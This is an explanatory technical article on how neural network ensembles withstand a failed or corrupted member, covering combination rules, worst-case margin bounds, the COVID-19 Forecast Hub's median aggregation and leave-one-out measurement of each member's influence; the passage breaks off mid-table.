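# How neural network ensembles cope with one bad member, and how leave-one-out analysis measures each member's influence

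## What an ensemble is and how one member can fail

An ensemble of neural networks combines the outputs of M trained networks, called its members, into one prediction using a fixed rule. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called weights, and training changes those weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Many ensembles classify inputs, such as by assigning a picture of a handwritten digit to one of ten classes. Others predict quantities, such as how far a bumper beam will deform in a crash.

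*Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (Amir, Zelazny and colleagues, 2022) defines a deep ensemble as a set of independently trained networks. The members usually share one design and learn from the same data, but each is trained to reduce its own loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are, without regard to the others. Independent training therefore minimises the average of the members' losses, (1/M) Σⱼ L(fⱼ, y), where M is the number of members, fⱼ is the output of member j, y is the right answer and L is the loss (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023, *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*). Joint training instead minimises the loss of the averaged output.

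### Why copies of one network differ

Members that share a design and a data set still come out different because training involves chance. Training starts from random weights, goes through the examples in random order, and often flips or crops the pictures at random. Researchers disagree about which source matters most. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, cites two earlier studies that found that the starting weights matter more than the data order and one that found the reverse.

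Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, offer what is probably the best explanation of the disagreement. They varied one source of randomness at a time, trained 100 image classifiers for each, and found that every source produced about the same amount of difference. To find the smallest change that would do the same, they took two runs with identical random choices and altered a single weight in one of them by the smallest step the computer can represent, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, one run had reached 41.27% accuracy and the other 30.85%, although both finished near 90%. Training amplifies any disturbance, so it hardly matters where the disturbance comes from. Jordan replicated the finding but cautioned that it depends on how long training lasts. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025),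 in *The Butterfly Effect*, also found that tiny changes early in training make otherwise identical runs diverge.

People combine such copies because a mistake that comes from the accidents of one training run may not recur in another. If three classifiers each err on 10% of inputs, and err independently, at least two of them are right on 97.2% of inputs, so a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them. Real members share some of their mistakes, which makes the gain smaller. If members predict a quantity, each member's error has variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then the error of the average of M members has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M). This is σ²/M when ρ is 0 and σ² when ρ is 1. Amir and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which ten members that make mistakes on exactly the same inputs are no better on those inputs than one.

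*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) describes a second use for disagreement among members. Engineers often take the members' average as the prediction and their spread around it as an estimate of uncertainty.

### Rules for combining the outputs

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. A combination rule can use the scores, the probabilities, or only each member's top choice. The table shows invented outputs of five members for one input with three possible classes.

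| Member | Scores for A, B, C | Probabilities for A, B, C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2, 2.0, 0.0 | 0.52, 0.42, 0.06 | A |
| 2 | 2.0, 1.8, 0.0 | 0.51, 0.42, 0.07 | A |
| 3 | 2.4, 2.1, 0.0 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | A |
| 4 | 0.0, 4.0, 0.0 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | B |
| 5 | 0.0, 0.0, 12.0 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | C |
| Average | 1.32, 1.98, 2.40 | 0.32, 0.44, 0.24 | |
| Median | | 0.51, 0.42, 0.06 | |

Under majority voting, or hard voting, each member votes for one class and the class with the most votes wins. Here A wins with three votes. Probability averaging, or soft voting, picks the class with the highest average probability. Here that is B, because members 1 to 3 give A only a slightly higher probability than B, whereas member 4 gives B a probability close to 1. Score averaging takes the mean of the scores before softmax, and C wins only because member 5 gives it a score of 12. Scores have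 no upper limit, whereas probabilities cannot exceed 1, so one member can shift an average score much further than an average probability.

The median rule takes the median of the members' outputs for each class (with an even number of members, the mean of the two middle values) and picks the class with the highest median. Here it picks A. Tumer and Ghosh recommend rules of this kind in *Robust Combining of Disparate Classifiers through Order Statistics* when members differ widely in quality, because one member's large error shifts a median less than it can shift an average.

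Averaging probabilities and averaging scores are more closely related than the table suggests. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) treats rules for combining probabilities as one family of generalised means, indexed by a number r. The mean is the ordinary average at r = 1. As r approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks the classes exactly as score averaging does. The two kinds of averaging can still disagree on a given input, so it helps to check which one a study used. In *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles with empirical analysis*, Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025) average probabilities when they test their digit classifiers, but add up raw scores when they try to prove the same ensembles stable.

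### The ways a member fails

The simplest failure is a member that returns no output, for example when the machine running one of five networks loses power. The effect depends on the surrounding software. If the software averages the four remaining outputs, the ensemble is just smaller. If it fills the gap with zeros and still divides by five, the ranking of classes stays the same under either kind of averaging, but an ensemble that predicts a quantity gives an answer one fifth too low whenever the other four agree on a positive number. Under majority voting, a member filled with zeros votes for the first class on every input, because common numerical libraries return the first class when all values tie.

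A member can also perform poorly even when it works as designed. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained ten networks to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms when it hits a barrier. The networks differed only in their random seed, which set both the starting weights and the order of the data. Nine had test errors between 2.45% and 2.50%. The network with seed 3 reached its lowest training loss at pass 35 of 200 and ended with an error of 6.69%. Chavare deliberately kept it in the ensemble, arguing that an occasional bad run is part of the method.

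Such a run falls outside ordinary variation. Jordan estimates that the true accuracy of a standard image classifier trained to completion varies between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points. Some training procedures vary much more. When he adapted the language model BERT-Large to a new task 1,000 times, test accuracy differed by more than 15% between some runs.

Some members are accurate on most inputs but useless on a few classes. Kovács and colleagues built such members deliberately by training digit classifiers on data without three of the ten digits (0, 1 and 2 in one version). Such a network still has ten outputs, and its probabilities for a picture of a 0 still add up to 1. Because it has never seen a 0, it will most likely spread that probability over the digits it knows, and it may give one of them a high probability. Overall accuracy understates this defect,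 which is much clearer when accuracy is measured separately for each class.

An untrained network gives random output, and one can end up in an ensemble if, for instance, an operator loads a file of starting weights by mistake. Jordan tested untrained networks on a ten-class picture set. On average they scored 10%, which is chance level, with some as low as 6% and others as high as 14%. A stuck member, by contrast, pushes towards the same class every time. Tumer and Ghosh warn that one classifier that "repeatedly provides high values" can compromise a rule based on the largest output. Member 5 in the table would be stuck if it gave C a score of 12 for every input.

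The last kind of failure is deliberate. Suppose five networks filter e-mail and an attacker gains control of one. The attacker makes it give the highest possible score for "harmless" to messages from one address but leaves its behavior on ordinary mail unchanged, so it passes every accuracy check. An attacker who can also read the other four outputs can use the compromised network to sway only the decisions on which the others are nearly evenly divided, whereas random faults don't target such cases. Most of the security literature studies a different attack, in which someone alters the input and every member, though intact, receives the altered version.

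### Removing a member and replacing it

Removal means taking a member out and combining the remaining M − 1. Replacement means putting a different or faulty model in its place, so the ensemble still combines M models. Robustness studies use both, sometimes within one experiment, and the two can give different results for the same member.

Under probability averaging, the full ensemble in the table answers B. Removing member 4 leaves averages of 0.39 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.29 for C, so the answer becomes A. Replacing member 4 with a second copy of member 5 gives averages of 0.32, 0.25 and 0.44, so the answer becomes C. Both changes take away member 4's support for B, but replacement also adds a full member's weight toward C. A crash that the software detects resembles removal, while a network that keeps answering after it has gone wrong resembles replacement. An ensemble that passes a removal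 test may therefore still be vulnerable to the second, more troublesome fault.

Replacing a member can also repair an ensemble. Amir and colleagues train more networks than the ensemble needs, look for a member that often errs on the same inputs as the others, and replace it with a spare network that does so less often.

### Stable accuracy and stable predictions

Whether an ensemble withstands the removal or replacement of a member depends on which measure is supposed to stay the same. Most reports give accuracy, the share of inputs the ensemble classifies correctly. Another measure is the switch rate, the share of inputs on which the ensemble's predicted class changes when one member is removed or replaced. The two can differ widely, as an invented example with ten pictures of digits shows.

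| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True digit | 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Full ensemble | 3 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| One member removed | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Both ensembles get seven pictures right, so accuracy is unchanged, but half of the predictions are different. Pictures 2 and 5 went from right to wrong, and pictures 4 and 7 went from wrong to right, so their effects on accuracy cancel. Picture 9 went from one wrong digit to another, so comparing which pictures each ensemble got right would not reveal the change. Accuracy can never change by more than the switch rate, because an input's prediction must change for it to go from right to wrong. However, unchanged accuracy puts no useful limit on the switch rate.

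Such cancellation is common in real models. The image classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained all had accuracies close to 90%, yet any two of them disagreed on about 10.7% of the test pictures. The same arithmetic applies outside ensembles, when a single language model is compared with its compressed version. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) use "flips" for answers that change between right and wrong while overall accuracy stays similar. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 they were right on different questions.

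Which measure matters depends on who uses the prediction. A post office that sorts a million letters may care only about the total number of errors. But if a patient's diagnosis changes because one of five networks went offline, it doesn't help that patient if someone else's diagnosis changes the opposite way. Stability doesn't guarantee correctness either, since an ensemble that gives the same wrong answer before and after a failure still counts as stable.

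Anyone who relies on an ensemble therefore needs to know whether its prediction holds up if any one member fails, and how much each member affects that prediction. The two answers can differ. In the ten-picture case, removing one member left accuracy unchanged but changed half of the predictions.

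## Calculating how far one member can move the result

The combination rule limits how much harm a single member can do, and for most rules a few lines of arithmetic give the limit without removing or replacing a network. The limits below assume the worst case, in which the failing member produces whatever output hurts the prediction most. A prediction that survives this worst case is safe against any fault confined to one member, though one that doesn't may still survive a real fault, because most real faults do less damage.

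### Majority voting

Removing a member takes away one vote, so the lead changes by at most 1. It falls by 1 if the member voted for the winner. If a member switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, the lead falls by 2, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one. The winner therefore stays the same after any single removal if the lead is at least 2, and after any single replacement if the lead is at least 3. One removal can turn a lead of 1 into a tie, and one switched vote can do the same to a lead of 2. The outcome then depends on how the software breaks ties.

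The same reasoning covers several faulty members. If k votes switch from the winner to the runner-up, a lead of L shrinks to L − 2k. If the original winner wins ties, the lead must become negative to overturn the result, which takes floor(L/2) + 1 switched votes, where floor means rounding down. With more than two classes, this is the minimum number of changed votes, because moving a vote from the winner to a third class narrows the lead over the runner-up by only 1.

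Kovács and colleagues define "voting robustness" as the smallest number of members whose predictions must change before the ensemble's decision does. The definition is sensible, but they then equate this number with the lead. In their example, six of ten members vote for the winning class, so the lead is two, and two votes must switch to change the decision. The two numbers differ when the lead is larger.

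| Votes among ten members, two classes | Lead | Switched votes needed to overturn the result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 to 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 to 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 to 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 to 0 | 10 | 6 |

If four of the eight majority members switch sides in an 8 to 2 vote, the result becomes 4 to 6, so four faulty members can overturn a lead of six. Treating the lead as the number of faulty members needed to change the answer therefore overstates the ensemble's robustness, by almost a factor of two when the lead is large. The lead is the number of the winner's supporters that must drop out to produce a tie. The equation therefore roughly suits members that crash, but Kovács and colleagues define robustness in terms of members that change their predictions.

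### Averaged probabilities

For each member k, let d_k be its probability for the winning class minus its probability for the runner-up. Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so d_k lies between −1 and 1. The margin m is the average of these differences over all M members, so they add up to M·m.

If member k is removed, the remaining differences add up to M·m − d_k, and the winner stays ahead as long as this sum is positive. Since d_k is at most 1, a margin above 1/M guarantees that the winner stays ahead whichever member is removed. If a faulty model replaces member k and contributes d′_k, the new margin is m − (d_k − d′_k)/M. The margin falls most, by 2/M, when a member that fully supported the winner (d_k = 1) is replaced by one that fully supports the runner-up (d′_k = −1). A margin above 2/M therefore guarantees that the winner stays ahead after any single replacement. For five members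 the two thresholds are 0.2 and 0.4, and for ten members 0.1 and 0.2. The same thresholds cover the other classes, because the winner's gap over each of them is at least as large as the margin.

These thresholds are the lowest possible without more information. For example, suppose four members are evenly split between two classes and the fifth is certain of one of them. The margin is then exactly 0.2, and removing the fifth member leaves a tie.

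Usually, though, the operator has each member's output on file and can use a sharper test. The winner stays ahead of the runner-up after member k is removed exactly when m > d_k/M. It stays ahead after any replacement of member k exactly when m > (1 + d_k)/M. The operator has to run these tests separately for every rival class, because a member that barely distinguishes the winner from the runner-up may be the only one keeping a third class from winning. The invented five-member example from the previous section shows how these tests differ from the general guarantees. Class B beat class A there by 0.12, a margin too small for either guarantee.

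| Member | Its probability for B minus its probability for A | B's gap over A if the member drops out | B's gap over A if the member turns wholly to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.175 | −0.060 |
| 2 | −0.09 | 0.173 | −0.062 |
| 3 | −0.15 | 0.188 | −0.050 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.085 | −0.268 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.150 | −0.080 |

Removing member 4 is the only removal that puts A ahead. Removing any of the first three increases B's lead over A, because those members preferred A. No single removal can put C ahead, because B's lead over C summed across the five members is 5 × 0.20 = 1.00, and no member contributes more than 0.94 of it. However, the prediction would also change if a fault made any one of the five give A a probability of 1, so an operator who ran only the removal test would wrongly conclude that the prediction depends on member 4 alone.

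Candel and Naccache (2021), in *Noise-Resilient Ensemble Learning using Evidence Accumulation*, make the same distinction for classifiers spread over a computer network. They note that redundancy makes an ensemble resilient to the absence of several members, whereas a corrupted member amounts to a less accurate one and harms the group. The factor of two between the thresholds explains this difference, at least in the worst case.

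Removing one member can't change the prediction on inputs with a margin above 1/M, so the switch rate can't exceed the share of inputs with a margin of 1/M or less. Anyone who has saved the ensemble's averaged outputs can calculate this share without rerunning any networks. The average margin over a data set can't replace this share, because it can be high even when two classes are nearly tied on many inputs. If the members have unequal weights that add up to 1, member k's weight w_k replaces 1/M, so the thresholds become w_k and 2w_k.

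### Averaged scores

Score averaging has no such limit. In an ensemble with five members and two classes, suppose four members score A above B by 5, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.3% for A, and the fifth scores B above A by 40. The gaps add up to 20 − 40 = −20, so B wins. Under probability averaging, the fifth member could subtract at most 1 from the sum of the gaps, and A would win by an average of 0.59.

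More confident sound members wouldn't solve the problem, because a faulty member can always produce a larger score. No margin between averaged scores, however wide, guarantees that a prediction survives the replacement or removal of one member. For example, if one member has a gap of +40 and the other four have gaps of −5, the average gap is +4, but removing the first member changes it to −5 and reverses the prediction. The link between score averaging and the geometric mean of the probabilities also shows how much influence one member can have. A geometric mean approaches zero when any of its factors does, so a single member can veto a class by giving it a probability close enough to zero.

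A simple remedy is to clip every score to the range from −c to c. A member's gap between two classes then stays between −2c and 2c, and the earlier argument applies with thresholds of 2c/M for removal and 4c/M for replacement. Ensembles that predict a quantity have the same weakness as score averaging unless the software restricts predictions to a plausible range.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove a general version of this weakness for training that runs on many machines at once. In each round, every machine, or worker, proposes a change to the network's weights, and a central server combines the proposals. Some workers may be "Byzantine", meaning they can behave in any way, know what the others propose and work together. If the server forms a weighted sum λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ of the proposals, where no λ is zero, then a single Byzantine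 worker, say the nth, can make the sum equal any vector U by submitting (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/λₙ. For example, if four honest workers submit 10, 11, 12 and 13 and the fifth wants the average to be 100, it submits 454.

The theorem is about training updates, but its proof uses only algebra, so it applies equally to an ensemble that averages scores or predicted quantities. It doesn't carry over to averaged probabilities, even though that rule is also linear, because the vector the attacker needs would usually contain numbers below 0 or above 1. This protection comes entirely from the restricted range, so if each member converts its own scores to probabilities, the combining software has to check the range itself. Otherwise, a corrupted member can send 12 in place of a probability, and the limit of 2/M no longer holds.

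Blanchard and colleagues point out that the server could also give the bad worker a weight of zero, but it would first have to identify that worker.

### The median and other robust rules

The median limits the effect of a bad member without requiring anyone to detect it. Suppose four sound members predict a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ d and a fifth predicts x, which may be any number. The median is the third of the five values in order, which is b if x is below b, c if x is above c, and x otherwise. The result therefore always stays between b and c, the middle two sound values. For example, if four networks predict that a beam will bend by 41, 42, 44 and 45 mm and a fifth predicts 300 mm, the mean is 94.4 mm and the median is 44 mm. If the fifth predicts −300 mm instead, the mean is −25.6 mm and the median is 42 mm.

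Blanchard and colleagues state that when fewer than half of the values are faulty, the median lies between values from correct participants. With two faulty members out of five, it can lie anywhere from the lowest to the highest of the three sound values. With three faulty members, it is no longer guaranteed to lie within the range of the sound values.

The guarantee depends on how closely the sound members agree. In the five-member classification example, the median rule picks A because three members give A a probability just over 0.5. Without member 3, the remaining probabilities for A are 0.52, 0.51, 0.02 and 0.00. Their median is about 0.27, while the median for B is 0.42, so the answer changes to B. The median stops one member from deciding the result with an extreme output, but a member with an ordinary output can still decide it when the others are split.

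The median is also less precise than the mean when no member is faulty. If five members' errors are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², their mean has variance 0.2σ² and their median about 0.287σ², so the median's typical error is about 20% larger. For large ensembles, the ratio of the variances approaches π/2, or about 1.57. The difference is smaller when members share errors, because no combination rule reduces the shared part. If half of each member's error variance comes from a component common to all five, the variance of the median is only about 7% above that of the mean. If an operator can identify the faulty network, removing it and averaging the other four gives a more precise result (variance 0.25σ² with independent errors) than taking the median of all five.

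The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, is a compromise between the mean and the median. For five members with independent normal errors, its variance is about 0.227σ², so it loses much less precision than the median. One extreme value still can't move it far. In the beam example with the 300 mm prediction, it gives 43.7 mm.

Taking a median class by class, or weight by weight, treats each number separately. Other rules treat a member's whole output as one point in space. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding workers can defeat the rule of picking the proposal with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One submits a vector distant enough to pull the centre of all the proposals far from the honest ones, and the other submits that centre, which the rule then picks. Their own rule, Krum, counts only the distances from each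 proposal to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of workers and up to f of them are faulty. Their proof requires n > 2f + 2, so five workers are enough to cope with one faulty one, provided the honest proposals don't scatter too widely. In its basic form Krum returns a single worker's proposal, so an ensemble that used it would lose most of the benefit of averaging. For the same kind of training, *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) averages the proposals in groups and takes the geometric median of the group averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them.

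### Why the COVID-19 Forecast Hub gave up the mean

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had to choose between these rules. From April 2020 it collected weekly forecasts from many research teams, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) based its official forecasts on the combined result. The teams used different kinds of models and different data, so the members weren't copies of one network. Each team submitted a set of quantiles, such as the numbers of deaths it gave the true figure a 50% and a 97.5% chance of staying below, and the Hub combined the teams' values for each quantile. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, count four models that forecast deaths at the start of their study period, so each would have had a quarter of the weight in an equal-weight mean. In the first ten months of 2021,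 an average of 41.2 models forecast deaths each week.

The Hub began with the mean and switched to the median in July 2020 because teams occasionally submitted wildly wrong forecasts, as Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) explain in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. The causes were software errors, bad assumptions or models that couldn't handle odd data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's figures contained a large spike in deaths that officials later spread over earlier weeks, and forecasts for the state differed by several orders of magnitude. Ray and colleagues found that the mean and median scored about the same in most weeks, but that the mean sometimes failed badly, generally when a member had submitted an extreme forecast. For most combinations of target and period, the median had both the better average score and the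 better worst case. The median is less precise than the mean when errors are normally distributed, but that evidently mattered less here than the outliers, which were far more common than a normal distribution would predict.

The median had a different drawback, because its forecasts tended to be lower than the mean's. The combined forecasts for cases were already too low, so using the median made their stated probabilities less reliable. For deaths, neither rule consistently gave more reliable probabilities.

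A more fundamental objection is that the outlier may be right, and the arithmetic of a combination rule cannot distinguish a faulty member from an accurate one. In July 2021, only one model in the Hub predicted the rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave. It had the best score by a wide margin, but a few weeks later it had the worst, because it predicted further growth as the wave receded. Such a model has little effect on an equal-weight median in either case. Ray and colleagues considered screening out extreme forecasts before combining them, but warned that a screen could easily discard the few models that had captured exponential growth.

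They also tried giving more weight to models with a good record. This worked well enough for deaths that the Hub adopted a weighted median in November 2021. A weighted median is the lowest value at which the forecasts at or below it hold at least half of the total weight, so a model with more than half of the weight would determine the result alone. An experimental version for cases did badly around the peaks because it shifted weight to models like the Delta one just as they began to fail. Capping any one model's weight at 0.2 or 0.3 improved case scores considerably, and in January 2022 the Hub set a cap of 0.3 for its weighted ensembles.

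The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub also moved from mean to median, according to *The influence of ensemble size and composition*. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that a joint German and Polish project named the median in its study protocol as the main rule for combining forecasts, in case of technical errors among the members. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), however, used an equal-weight mean in *Beyond forecast leaderboards* to measure how much individual models contributed to combined forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. An outlying model can move a mean much further than a median, so their scores don't necessarily describe the Hub's official ensemble.

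### A vote of five members

The limits on votes and margins apply to one input at a time. Over many inputs, how often one member's failure changes the result depends on how often the other members are close to a tie. This frequency can be calculated exactly for a majority vote of five members between two classes, assuming that each sound member is wrong on 10% of inputs and that the members err independently.

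With one member set aside, at least three of the other four are wrong on 0.37% of inputs, and the ensemble errs on those inputs whatever the fifth member outputs. The four split two against two on 4.86% of inputs, where the fifth member's vote determines the result. On the remaining inputs, at least three of the four are right, so the fifth can't change the result. The ensemble therefore errs on 0.37% + 4.86% × q of inputs, where q is the probability that the fifth member is wrong.

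| Fifth member | q | Ensemble's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.86% |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 2.8% |
| Always wrong | 1 | 5.2% |

One member that is always wrong multiplies the number of errors by six, to 5.2% of inputs, though the ensemble still makes about half as many errors as any sound member alone. Removing the bad member and settling ties by tossing a coin cuts the error rate to 2.8%. Replacing the bad member with a random guesser gives exactly the same rate, because the guess affects the result only when the other four are tied, and then it acts as a coin toss. Three sound members also err on 2.8% of inputs, so adding a fourth doesn't improve accuracy, since its vote can change the result only by creating a tie.

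Nearly all of the benefit in these figures comes from independence. If the sound members made identical mistakes, the error rate would be 10% with or without a faulty fifth member, since the other four would never split. In a more realistic intermediate case, every sound member fails on the same 5% of inputs and makes the rest of its errors independently. The healthy ensemble then errs on 5.1% of inputs, and on 6.5% with one member always wrong. The failure adds only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 4.4 under independence, but mainly because voting was correcting fewer errors before the failure. A small drop in accuracy after a failure can therefore mean that the other members compensate for each other's mistakes, or that they all make the same ones.

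### A theorem on unstable predictions

*Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles* (Kedziora, 2024) shows that an ensemble's answer can change even when no member fails or changes its ranking of the classes. In its example, the ensemble averages the outputs of three decision trees (simple classifiers that apply a series of tests to the input) for three classes. For one input, every tree gives 0.40 to class 1, while class 2 gets 0.34, 0.35 and 0.50, an average of 0.397, so class 1 wins. For a second input, the only difference is that the first tree raises class 2 to 0.36 and lowers class 3 by the same amount. The average for class 2 rises to 0.403 and class 2 wins, although every tree ranks the three classes in the same order as before.

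The theorem generalises this. It applies when there are at least three classes, when every member is flexible enough to produce any ranking of them, and when the combination rule doesn't simply follow one member. Every such ensemble has at least one of the following defects for some set of outputs:

- All members prefer one class to another, and the ensemble doesn't.
- The ensemble's choice between two classes reverses although no member has reversed its own.
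- Adding or deleting a class that the ensemble would never have chosen changes its choice among the others.

The proof adapts Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting system for three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Majority voting and probability averaging both have the second defect. For example, suppose four of seven members vote for A and three vote for B, so A wins under majority voting. Two of A's supporters then switch to C but still rank A above B. B now wins with three votes to two each for A and C, even though no member has changed its view of A against B. Learning the members' weights from data doesn't help, because the second defect remains if all the weights are positive, and a negative weight introduces the first.

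The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. To show that they occur on real inputs, Kedziora also has to assume that every possible combination of member outputs arises for some input, which is a strong assumption for five similar networks trained on the same data. He also proves that the defects can disappear as the training data grow without limit, provided that every member ends up ranking the classes correctly for every input. This works because the members then agree, so it also removes the disagreement that makes an ensemble useful.

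For someone who checks an ensemble, the tree example is less alarming than the theorem, because the margin test would have flagged the prediction on the first input as unprotected before the first tree's output changed. With three members, a margin has to exceed 2/3 to be safe from an arbitrary change in one of them, and class 1 led by only 0.003.

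## Removing members in turn and recording what changes

The limits on votes and margins assume the worst possible fault, whereas leave-one-out analysis measures how much an ensemble depends on each of its actual members. The analyst takes out one member, combines the rest, compares the result with that of the full ensemble, puts the member back and moves on to the next. This needs no retraining, because the remaining members are unchanged.

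### The procedure

The analyst first sets aside test inputs with known answers that no member was trained on, since a member trained on some of them would look better than it is. Every member then processes every input once, and the analyst saves the outputs. Five digit classifiers and 10,000 pictures produce 500,000 probabilities, which fit in a few megabytes. The analyst should save the values that the combination rule uses and leave them unrounded, since rounding creates ties.

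To find the mean without member j, the analyst adds up the members' outputs for each input, subtracts member j's output and divides by M − 1. Under majority voting, the analyst removes member j's vote from the count. For a median, the computer has to sort the remaining outputs again. If the members have weights w_j that add up to 1, the weighted mean without member j is (mean − w_j f_j)/(1 − w_j), where f_j is member j's output. Dividing by 1 − w_j scales up the other weights so that they add up to 1 again.

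An analyst could also choose new weights after each removal, which lets the other members make up for part of the loss. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models that forecast events. It allowed five forecasts per question, found the best way to divide them among five models, and compared this with the best division that left out a given model. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro alone lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the two were largely interchangeable. These figures show how hard a model is to replace, whereas plain removal shows the immediate effect of losing it.

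For each member, the analyst records the leave-one-out score, the switch rate and the change in margin. It is also useful to record the share of inputs with a small margin. Kovács and colleagues use the first three measures and keep the test inputs and all random choices fixed, so that any difference comes from the change of members. For their intact ensembles of five digit classifiers, the average leave-one-out score is within 0.001 percentage points of zero, and the switch rate is zero for three of the five network designs. Such zeros should be checked, because five identical copies of one network would also produce them.

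*modelimportance* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that measures each member's influence from a table of stored forecasts. For every forecasting task, the package scores the full ensemble and each ensemble with one member removed, and takes the difference. It then averages the differences over tasks. The number of reduced ensembles grows only in proportion to the number of members, and a run with up to ten models and 100 tasks took about 12 seconds at most.

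Averaging a model's scores can mislead by hiding how much a single week contributes. In one worked example, three models forecast weekly flu admissions to hospitals in Massachusetts and Texas. For one week in Texas, the true number was 1,781, and the two models with a forecast predicted 1,052 and 688. Their average missed by 911. Without the lower forecast, the miss would have been 729, so that model scored −182. Its other two scores were about −22 and −21, so that one week produced most of its average of −75.

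How an analyst handles missing forecasts matters just as much. The third model had no forecast for that week because it had been deleted to show the effect. The model's average score was +37 if the gap was skipped and −18 if it was filled with the week's worst score. An analyst should therefore look at the individual scores as well as their average.

### How certain the scores are

A leave-one-out score depends on which inputs are in the test set. The paired bootstrap estimates how much the score would vary from one test set to another. It draws n inputs at random from the n test inputs, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then recomputes the score on this sample, and repeats the process thousands of times. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of e-mail agents, uses 10,000 repetitions. The range spanned by the middle 95% of the scores is the 95%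 confidence interval.

Each draw must use the same inputs for the full and the reduced ensemble. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that a question that is difficult for one system tends to be difficult for the other, so its difficulty cancels in the difference and the interval becomes narrower. The full and reduced ensembles should benefit more than most pairs because they share all but one member. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the paired bootstrap for graded measures, which would include squared error and the margin.

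Accuracy needs more care, because removing one member often changes only a few predictions. Suppose a removal turns four right answers wrong and no wrong answers right. Nearly every bootstrap draw includes at least one of the four and so shows a loss, which makes the p-value (the chance of a result this lopsided if the removal made no real difference) about 0.04. But if each changed answer were equally likely to get better or worse, all four would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The bootstrap p-value is about a third of that, so it overstates the evidence.

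The exact McNemar test does the second calculation. If b answers go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the p-value is

p = 2 Σᵢ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b+c), with i running from 0 to the smaller of b and c,

where C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from b + c, and p is capped at 1. Answers that stay right or stay wrong don't enter the formula, so a larger test set helps only if it yields more changes. Eleven losses against three gains give p = 0.057, whether the test set has 500 inputs or 50,000. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) relies on the exact test whenever fewer than ten predictions differ.

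Testing every member also raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Dividing the threshold by the number of members corrects for this. Anyone who then drops the worst member should measure the smaller ensemble on fresh data, because results on the test set used to choose that member will be too optimistic.

Aitchison and colleagues had only 113 questions and computed no bootstrap intervals, so they treat the ranking of the models as reliable but the sizes of the differences as approximate. They probably trust the ranking too much, since resampling the questions could easily reverse the order of two models that both score below 0.1.

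### How removal changes a mean and its error

For an ensemble that averages its outputs, two short formulas explain most of what a leave-one-out table shows. The M outputs add up to M × mean, so the mean without member j is (M × mean − f_j)/(M − 1). Subtracting the old mean gives the shift:

s_j = (mean − f_j)/(M − 1).

The mean moves away from the removed output by 1/(M − 1) of the distance between them. Let e be the full ensemble's error, which is its mean minus the true value. Removal changes the squared error from e² to (e + s_j)², so it changes by

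s_j (2e + s_j).

This is also the leave-one-out score when performance is measured as negative squared error. The score is positive if the ensemble gets worse without the member. It is negative only if removing the member shifts the mean toward the true value by less than twice the existing error, so that the mean ends up closer to the true value.

Suppose the true value is 10 and five members predict 10.2, 9.9, 10.1, 9.8 and 14. Their mean is 10.8.

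| Output removed | Mean of the rest | Squared error | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.80 | 0.64 | |
| 10.2 | 10.95 | 0.90 | +0.26 |
| 9.9 | 11.03 | 1.05 | +0.41 |
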